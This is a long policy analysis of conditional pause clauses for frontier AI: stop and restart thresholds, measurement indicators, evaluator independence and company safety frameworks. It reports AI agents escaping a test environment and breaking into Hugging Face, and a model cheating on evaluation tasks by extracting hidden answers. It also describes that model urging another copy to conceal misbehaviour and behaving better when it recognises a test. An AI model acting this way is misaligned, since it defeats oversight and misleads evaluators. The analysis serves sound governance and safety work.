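The AI Futures Project drew up its proposals in less than a week and offered its figures only as an example. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap each company at, say, 1 percent existential risk a month. The example assumes an 18-month period at full speed, three companies, and rules that could cut the total risk from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. The project calls this limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

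A monthly cap on hazard also only loosely limits total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The learn-first policy has a much lower total risk because its hazard is far below the cap for most of the period.

Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of comparable outcomes at 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57 or 0.69 if the ceiling falls in proportion, which would make it 0.0037 a month at a full-speed risk of 10 percent. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, it would be much easier to meet.

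The restart threshold depends directly on how the hazard splits between state and step. Nobody has measured this split, and the equal one used here is a modelling choice. If three-quarters of the full-speed hazard came from advancing to stronger models, the paused hazard would have to be below a quarter of the ceiling, or 0.0123 a month. If a quarter did, the paused hazard would only have to be below three-quarters of the ceiling.

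Assessors also cannot measure such hazards to four decimal places. If their estimate could be too low by a factor of three, a cautious regulator would divide the threshold by three, lowering it from 0.0246 to 0.0082. Allowing for such errors widens the gap beyond what is needed to prevent switching caused by noise.

The exact figures are therefore a poor basis for a clause, but the direction of the effects is more reliable. Restarting brings back a danger that nobody can observe during the pause, and a resumed project will soon produce stronger models. Both are reasons to set the restart threshold well below the stop threshold, even if switching were free and the measurements were perfect.

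### Whether a wide gap discourages pausing

The main objection to a wide gap is that companies will avoid triggering a pause if they expect it to be hard to end. Dixit's model supports this objection. In the model, a firm can leave the market for free, but it keeps operating until the price is 23 percent below its production cost because coming back would be expensive. A developer facing a strict restart test has the same reason to delay stopping.

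This reluctance isn't universal. Weeds (1999) modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that firms may abandon them quickly as prospects worsen, sometimes while they still expect a profit. But a frontier developer has a lot to lose from a long interruption, and much early evidence of danger will be ambiguous, so it would be unwise to assume that companies will volunteer to pause for six months or a year whenever they have doubts.

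An example with invented numbers suggests that at least one other remedy is better than narrowing the gap. Suppose a pause costs a company 1 unit a month, and ignoring a real danger eventually costs it 30. An employee finds a sign of danger that may be a false alarm. If every report leads to a six-month pause, reporting the sign benefits the company only when the chance of real danger is above 20 percent.

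Now suppose the company can restart after one month if further tests show a false alarm, and must stay paused for six months only if they confirm the danger. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 4 percent. Cutting every pause to one month would lower that threshold only slightly, to 3.3 percent, and would remove the long pause when the danger is real.

The further tests have to be fast for the quick exit to work, however. If they take three months instead of one, reporting is in the company's interest only when the chance of real danger is at least 11 percent. Preparing the tests before any pause begins would help keep the delay short.

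A separate exit for false alarms can't remove a company's incentive to hide a danger it knows is real. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to conclude that their AI isn't risky, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. The more a company stands to lose from a pause, the harder it will push, so a wide gap is safest when the company controls neither the tests nor the decision to stop.

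## What is measured, who measures it and who decides

A gap between the stop and restart thresholds prevents false restarts only if it is wider than the measurement error. For AI models, that error can be very large. Whoever picks the test and the scoring rule may then determine whether a pause starts or ends, perhaps without meaning to.

### Six indicators compared

The table covers six quantities that a clause could use as its trigger indicator. The second column assumes that the developer pauses and leaves the model unchanged.

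| Indicator | Can the reading improve during a pause? | Noise | When the reading arrives | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Very low | Before training starts | Get more ability from the same compute |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only if the test changes | Moderate to high | Once a version of the model exists | Choose easy tests or give the model weak tools |
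| Incident rate | Yes | High when incidents are rare | After the behaviour has happened | Monitor less, or define incidents narrowly |
| Perplexity | No | Low on a fixed set of text | During pre-training | Add ability in later training |
| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, if staff stop using the model | High | Months after the speed-up begins | Redefine a "generation" of models |
| Task time horizon | Only if the test or scoring changes | Very high for the strongest models | Often after release | Choose how to score cheating |

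Training compute is the one indicator that a developer knows before training begins. The compute used to train a finished model can never go down, so it can trigger a pause but can't show that the danger has passed. The Frontier Model Forum considers it at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on compute thresholds set in law, while the company's main policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, does not. Compute may be more useful for staging a restart, since a clause could let a developer resume with small training runs first.

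Dangerous-capability tests are closer to the real concern, but they become less useful over time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far the ability extends. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 newer vulnerabilities. A clause that named a score on the old test would have needed a new number. With only 20 items, scores also vary considerably by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent and the items are independent, its score has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point gap in the earlier weapons example.

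Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test several agents working together than when they test a single model.

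An incident rate can fall during a pause, but the rate depends heavily on who counts the incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general has called this one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records a pause in OpenAI's work as an incident or hazard, so a count that included such entries would rise whenever a company paused as a precaution.

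The measured rate also depends on how closely the developer looks. Suppose monitors catch 80 percent of unauthorised actions and report 4 per 10,000 runs, so the true rate is 5. If they later catch only 40 percent, they will report 2 even though the true rate hasn't changed, and that lower figure might satisfy a restart threshold. The developer can estimate the catch rate by planting fake incidents, though real ones may be harder to spot.

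Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the log-perplexity over N tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower value means better prediction and usually a more capable model, so a clause would stop work when the value falls too far. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began resolving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40 to 47 percent as the value fell from 0.91 to 0.76. A small change in the value can therefore accompany a large change in ability.

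Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which a later section covers. A perplexity threshold would trigger a pause early, because developers can measure perplexity during pre-training. But it would miss whatever a model gains afterwards, including nearly all of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the two models scored about the same, although almost three years separated them, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before answering.

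Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI, for example, tests on its own internal code. A perplexity score also doesn't identify a particular danger. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

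### A research speed-up that may come to light too late

Developers watch for a speed-up in AI research because models that do much of the work on their successors could outpace safety research. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can make a generation's worth of progress happen five times faster and sustain that pace for several months.

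The requirement to sustain the speed-up lets a lot of progress through. If research runs at a times its old speed for T months before anyone has to act, then

$$\text{progress before the stop} = a \times T$$

in months at the old pace. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up produces 30 months of ordinary progress before the threshold is met, and more if the speed-up builds gradually. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, five times faster for three months, allows 15. Anthropic has used a twofold speed-up as its threshold, and six months at that speed would produce 12.

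A persistence requirement adds a few weeks of exposure when the indicator is a noisy incident rate. When the indicator is the speed of progress itself, each month of waiting adds more risk the faster the danger grows.

But dropping the requirement would cause false alarms, because short-term measurements of research speed are unreliable. New generations of models arrive irregularly, and the company decides what counts as a new generation. Even the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for pre-training, which researchers have studied for years, is uncertain by a factor of three. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 percent interval).

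Staff surveys don't fill this gap very well either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's use of one in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR did not think the risk report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion.

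A model can also meet OpenAI's threshold through superhuman research ability, which should give an earlier warning. But the framework specifies no benchmark for this, and a model that outperforms the best researchers may already have changed how quickly its successor is developed. A lower speed-up threshold with a shorter waiting period seems better, as long as the clause includes the quick exit for false alarms described in the previous section.

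### One model, three time horizons

Instead of research speed, a clause could use the length of task that a model can complete. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, fits a curve that predicts a model's success from those times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so the results for the strongest models depend on a few long tasks.

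In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
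| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a clause stops work above 40 hours and allows a restart below 20. The developer may run or restart under the first estimate but must stop under the other two. For the lowest and highest estimates to both fall between the thresholds, where the choice of scoring would not matter, the stop threshold would have to be about 24 times the restart threshold. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. Drafters are unlikely to accept a gap that wide, and a paused model's horizon would have no way to fall far enough to allow a restart.

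The standard scoring method also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so worse behaviour could help to end a pause. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported that, under this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lower than its Claude Mythos.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. That seems a sensible way to handle bad data, but a clause that named only a number of hours would not allow it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. A clause meant to stop training needs the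 measurement much sooner.

### Models that recognise a test

More tests won't help if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

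Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks its rules in 8 percent of runs when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 75 percent of tests, evaluators measure a rate of 2 percent. If the next version detects 95 percent, they measure 0.4 percent. The measured rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the model behaves exactly as before in real use. Lowering the restart threshold doesn't solve this, because the tests always understate the true rate, and do so by more as models improve.

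METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch worse ones. But METR also wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A restart clause that relies on good behaviour should therefore require evidence from real internal use as well as from tests, and evaluators should check how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

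### Burden of proof

When the evidence is this weak, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what. The rule might let a company run a model until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or keep the model stopped until somebody shows that it is safe. Switching from the first rule to the second after a warning is a form of hysteresis.

Suppose the limit on some risk scale is 5, and evaluators can only place a model between 2 and 8, so they have shown neither that it is dangerous nor that it is safe. Work already running continues if nobody has raised an alarm, but work stopped by an alarm stays stopped until the top of the range falls below 5. The range of uncertainty thus serves the same purpose as a gap between stop and restart thresholds, and better measurement narrows it without anyone having to choose a second threshold.

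A more cautious rule stops work when danger cannot be ruled out and restarts it only when someone has shown that the work is safe. Read literally, these are the same test, because showing that something is safe means ruling out the danger. They differ in practice because the developer has to prove safety only after the first warning, and because a clause can require stronger proof for restarting than would have been enough to dismiss the warning.

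OpenAI used this kind of reasoning in August 2026, when it acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It said that preliminary tests meant it "cannot rule out" that the model had. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

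The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a faster version for individual activities. It describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They are therefore expected to pause it if they are still uncertain, even if they know no more about the activity than when they allowed it to run.

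In an invented example, 5 of 100 alerts are real. In half an hour, staff can correctly dismiss 80 of the false ones and confirm 2 of the real ones. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause the remaining 20 activities, including all 5 dangerous ones. If they had to confirm the danger before pausing, they would pause 2 and leave 3 dangerous activities running. OpenAI's rule also causes 15 unnecessary pauses, which are easy to accept if each lasts an afternoon but much harder to accept if each lasts six months.

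OpenAI's post gives no matching rule for what staff must show before they resume an activity paused this way. The pause rule also depends on the monitors, so it can't shift the burden of proof for behaviour that never triggers an alert.

### Measuring, stopping and permitting a restart

A conditional pause needs someone to measure the indicator, someone to order the stop and someone to permit the restart. Companies often give all three jobs to the same small group, but the jobs call for different qualities. Measuring takes access and technical skill. Ordering a stop takes speed, and a mistaken stop usually does little harm if someone corrects it soon, so a clause can let any of several people order one independently. The restart decision can be slower and require several people to agree, because a mistaken restart may be impossible to undo.

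When monitors page OpenAI staff, those staff can pause an activity within the hour. For larger decisions, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a model, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who permit a restart therefore answer to the company that loses money while work is stopped. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, made this complaint about the Hugging Face attack, pointing out that OpenAI employees had decided how quickly to resume training and testing the same models after only partial fixes.

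Developers will always do much of the measuring, since they have the best access to their systems and know them best. But they also have an interest in restarting, and they control what their employees tell outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator that a restart is premature.

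Outside evaluators have less to lose from a pause, but they usually depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, though companies have provided it with access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research* page.

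Outside evaluators are not always equipped for the job either. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators can also cause the kind of incident that a pause is meant to prevent. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests by two outside partners had let models act beyond their intended boundaries.

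Alaga and Schuett thought the most promising version was a single auditor shared by all developers, which would depend less on any one of them and could apply the same test to each. Trade secrets make this difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies feared evaluators would carry information to their rivals, and that one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A shared auditor could keep separate teams, but would then lose some of the benefit of comparing companies directly.

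Rivals could also try to influence a shared auditor, either to prolong a pause that covers only one company or to end an industry-wide pause early. They often know what to look for in a competitor's model, so it makes sense to let them submit evidence, but they shouldn't vote on when either kind of pause ends.

Unlike a voluntary evaluator, a regulator can demand information and forbid a restart. Government expertise without those powers isn't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours of expert work to find a way to defeat the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Anyone deciding on a restart needs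 the repaired safeguards to be properly tested.

Regulators are biased towards prolonging a pause, because people blame them for a disaster that follows an approved restart but seldom for the benefits lost during a pause. Political leaders who want their country's companies to stay ahead may push for a restart. In the United States, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it didn't create a regulator with power over restarts. Writing on OpenAI's behalf earlier that month, Lehane (2026) had called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

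It is probably best if developers and outside evaluators both take measurements, either can order a stop, and a regulator decides whether to permit the restart. If there is no regulator, a clause could require the company to get written agreement to the restart from an evaluator it cannot dismiss during the pause.

### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that month. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

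As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table lists the main terms of both companies'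 agreements.

| Evaluator and host | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
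| METR at OpenAI | Search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

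METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to the September pledge. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, raises more doubts about independence. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

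OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

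The terms do protect some independence. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions or refusals limit its conclusions. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a pause clause, this is the most important check an outsider can make, because someone has to establish whether the company stopped when it said it would and met its own conditions before resuming.

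The reported terms at both companies give evaluators the right to investigate and, in some cases, to publish, but the companies keep the power to stop and restart work. Most of OpenAI's agreements are also short pilots, and an evaluator that leaves after six weeks or four months may be gone when the next pause begins or when OpenAI decides to end it.

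## What company safety frameworks say about stopping and restarting

AI companies decide when to restart their own work, mostly under conditions they wrote themselves and published in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks include a promise to halt under some circumstances, but few describe in more than a phrase how the halt would end.

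### How common halting clauses are

In March 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. By December, its counts had risen to nine and eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both kinds. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere had neither.

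These counts include some very weak clauses. NVIDIA is on the development list for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying what would trigger a pause or end it. Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". That sets an end condition, but an outsider would struggle to tell when it had been met.

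Magic, which builds coding models, has a clause that is easier to check. If its models score above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it halts development until the tests are ready. A separate clause covers what happens if the tests find dangerous capabilities.

### Four companies' clauses compared

The table compares the main pause clauses of four leading developers. Anthropic's clause comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The others come mainly from the texts METR quoted in December 2025: Meta's Frontier AI Framework, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be current.

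| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | A model in development reaches a Critical capability threshold | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A model appears to "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe |
| **What stops** | Development and deployment, as needed | Further development | Further development or deployment, unless the risk is acceptable | Development |
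| **Restart condition** | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard" | The model poses "an acceptable level of risk" | "adequate mitigations have been identified" |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an outside trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company, by its own assessment | The company, by its own assessment |
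| **If rivals go ahead** | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under several conditions | Security may match that of similar models elsewhere | No explicit exception, but a rival's model could make Meta's less "unique" |

The restart conditions require different amounts of work. OpenAI has to specify safeguards and Meta has to identify them, while Google DeepMind's examples of acceptable risk refer to safeguards the company has applied and assessed. Anthropic's previous policy, version 2.2, was stricter about training than any of these. Under it, if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient for the new model.

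Suppose a company stops on 1 March. It finishes a written plan for its safeguards on 1 April, builds them by 1 July, and completes tests showing that they work on 1 September. Read literally, OpenAI's and Meta's clauses would allow a restart on 1 April, before the company had built the protection that the pause was for. Google DeepMind's would allow one in July at the earliest, and Anthropic's old clause would allow one in September.

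### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI can keep developing a model with a High capability under suitable security controls, but needs robust safeguards before deploying it. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

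According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

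The halt can be read as OpenAI admitting that it had not yet worked out what a Critical standard should contain. But a company can specify a standard just by writing a document. OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model during development. The best reading is therefore that the halt lasts until OpenAI has written the standard, and development then continues only with safeguards that meet it. The clause would be clearer if it ended the halt when the safeguards were working.

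Even on that reading, OpenAI writes the test during the pause and then decides whether it has passed, a circularity that critics pointed out in 2026. The chief executive or a delegate can also accept any remaining risk. The framework would be stronger if OpenAI had to publish the Critical standard before a model came near the threshold, because it would then have less reason to fit the standard to its existing safeguards.

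OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tied restarting to a model's score after safeguards. According to METR, the company graded models as low, medium, high or critical before and after adding safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below afterwards. Development of a critical model could therefore resume once better safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI did the grading itself, which was a weakness, but it could not have passed the test just by writing a plan.

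The current clause also doesn't cover cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. It applies when a model "reaches" the threshold, so it didn't strictly apply to Astra in August 2026. OpenAI imposed a partial pause anyway. This was narrower than a halt on all further development, because Astra work could continue wherever it met the new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

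### Whether any framework has a harder test for restarting

In the clauses METR quotes, none of the twelve frameworks sets a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping, and neither does Anthropic's 2026 policy. If a framework has a restart condition, it is generally the same standard the company had to meet to avoid stopping.

Meta comes closest to an exception. It ranks risk as moderate, high or critical, and stops development at critical. During the pause, it tries to reduce the risk to moderate, two levels down, but promises this only "to the extent possible". The pause ends once Meta has identified adequate mitigations. If Meta had to reach moderate before resuming, the framework would have a gap between its stopping and restarting thresholds, because a model at the high level could stay in development if it had never stopped but could not return to development after a pause.

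Meta's framework also allows for false alarms. While development is paused, Meta checks whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. A model might help with every laboratory step towards a weapon, while the attackers still had no way to obtain a key material. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds new threat scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. This could end an unnecessary pause quickly, but it also lets Meta restart by changing the rule that triggered the pause. An outside check on the new scenarios would make the decision to restart more credible.

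Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) added an extra step rather than a higher standard. The company could deploy or store a model that was far enough below the capability threshold for existing safeguards to be adequate. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic first had to install the stronger safeguards and repeat its capability assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. The repeated assessment would have caught some progress made during a pause, but the policy didn't require any margin for progress afterwards.

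xAI has the most precise numbers, although they apply only to deployment. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits work like a thermostat with a single setting. Suppose the biology and chemistry test had 200 restricted questions and a model's true answer rate were 5.5 percent, slightly too high. It would still pass about one time in three by chance. A rule that required a failed model to score below 1 in 40 on the retest would largely prevent this.

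Companies may have omitted a higher bar for restarting than for stopping because they wrote these frameworks mainly to avoid pausing. If a developer expects to have its safeguards ready in time, it has little reason to plan for restarting. The omission matters more once companies pause, as several did in 2026.

### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Changes to Anthropic's policy may therefore influence other companies too.

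The first version also required a safety buffer. Anthropic had to design its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, leaving room for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer. Its methods couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on rough ones. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and replaced fixed tests with a requirement for Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

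Version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic could still change what counted as adequate. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from users who defeated a model's refusals than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a company that can revise a standard shortly before having to meet it could do the same during a pause.

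Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for strong arguments that a model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

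Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that specific lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to define what kind of argument a developer has to make.

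Critics object that Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that mattered most. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the new version among his complaints about the company, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded with a list of costly safety decisions, including a delay to the company's Mythos model. Other critics argue that the original promise was plainly unconditional, and that if Anthropic had always meant it to depend on rivals, it could have said so in 2023.

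Anthropic's argument is a good reason to allow an exception when a careless rival is close behind, but a weaker reason to remove the general duty to pause, because the company may often not know how close or careful its rivals are. The old policy required Anthropic to pause when it lacked this information unless it could justify an exception, while the new one lets it continue unless it has enough evidence to trigger a narrower duty.

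Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it. It did so in November, delaying training of its next model by six weeks in what Amodei called a proactive step, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A voluntary pause can be as useful as a required one, but the company can end it whenever it likes.

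### The duty that remains at Anthropic

Anthropic still has to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a year's progress were normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in effective compute, a doubled pace would make it 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

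In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the old pace, but AI tools multiply that reduced pace by 2.4. The overall pace is then only 1.2 times the old one, so the model doesn't qualify on this test, even though AI accounts for more than half of the progress. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

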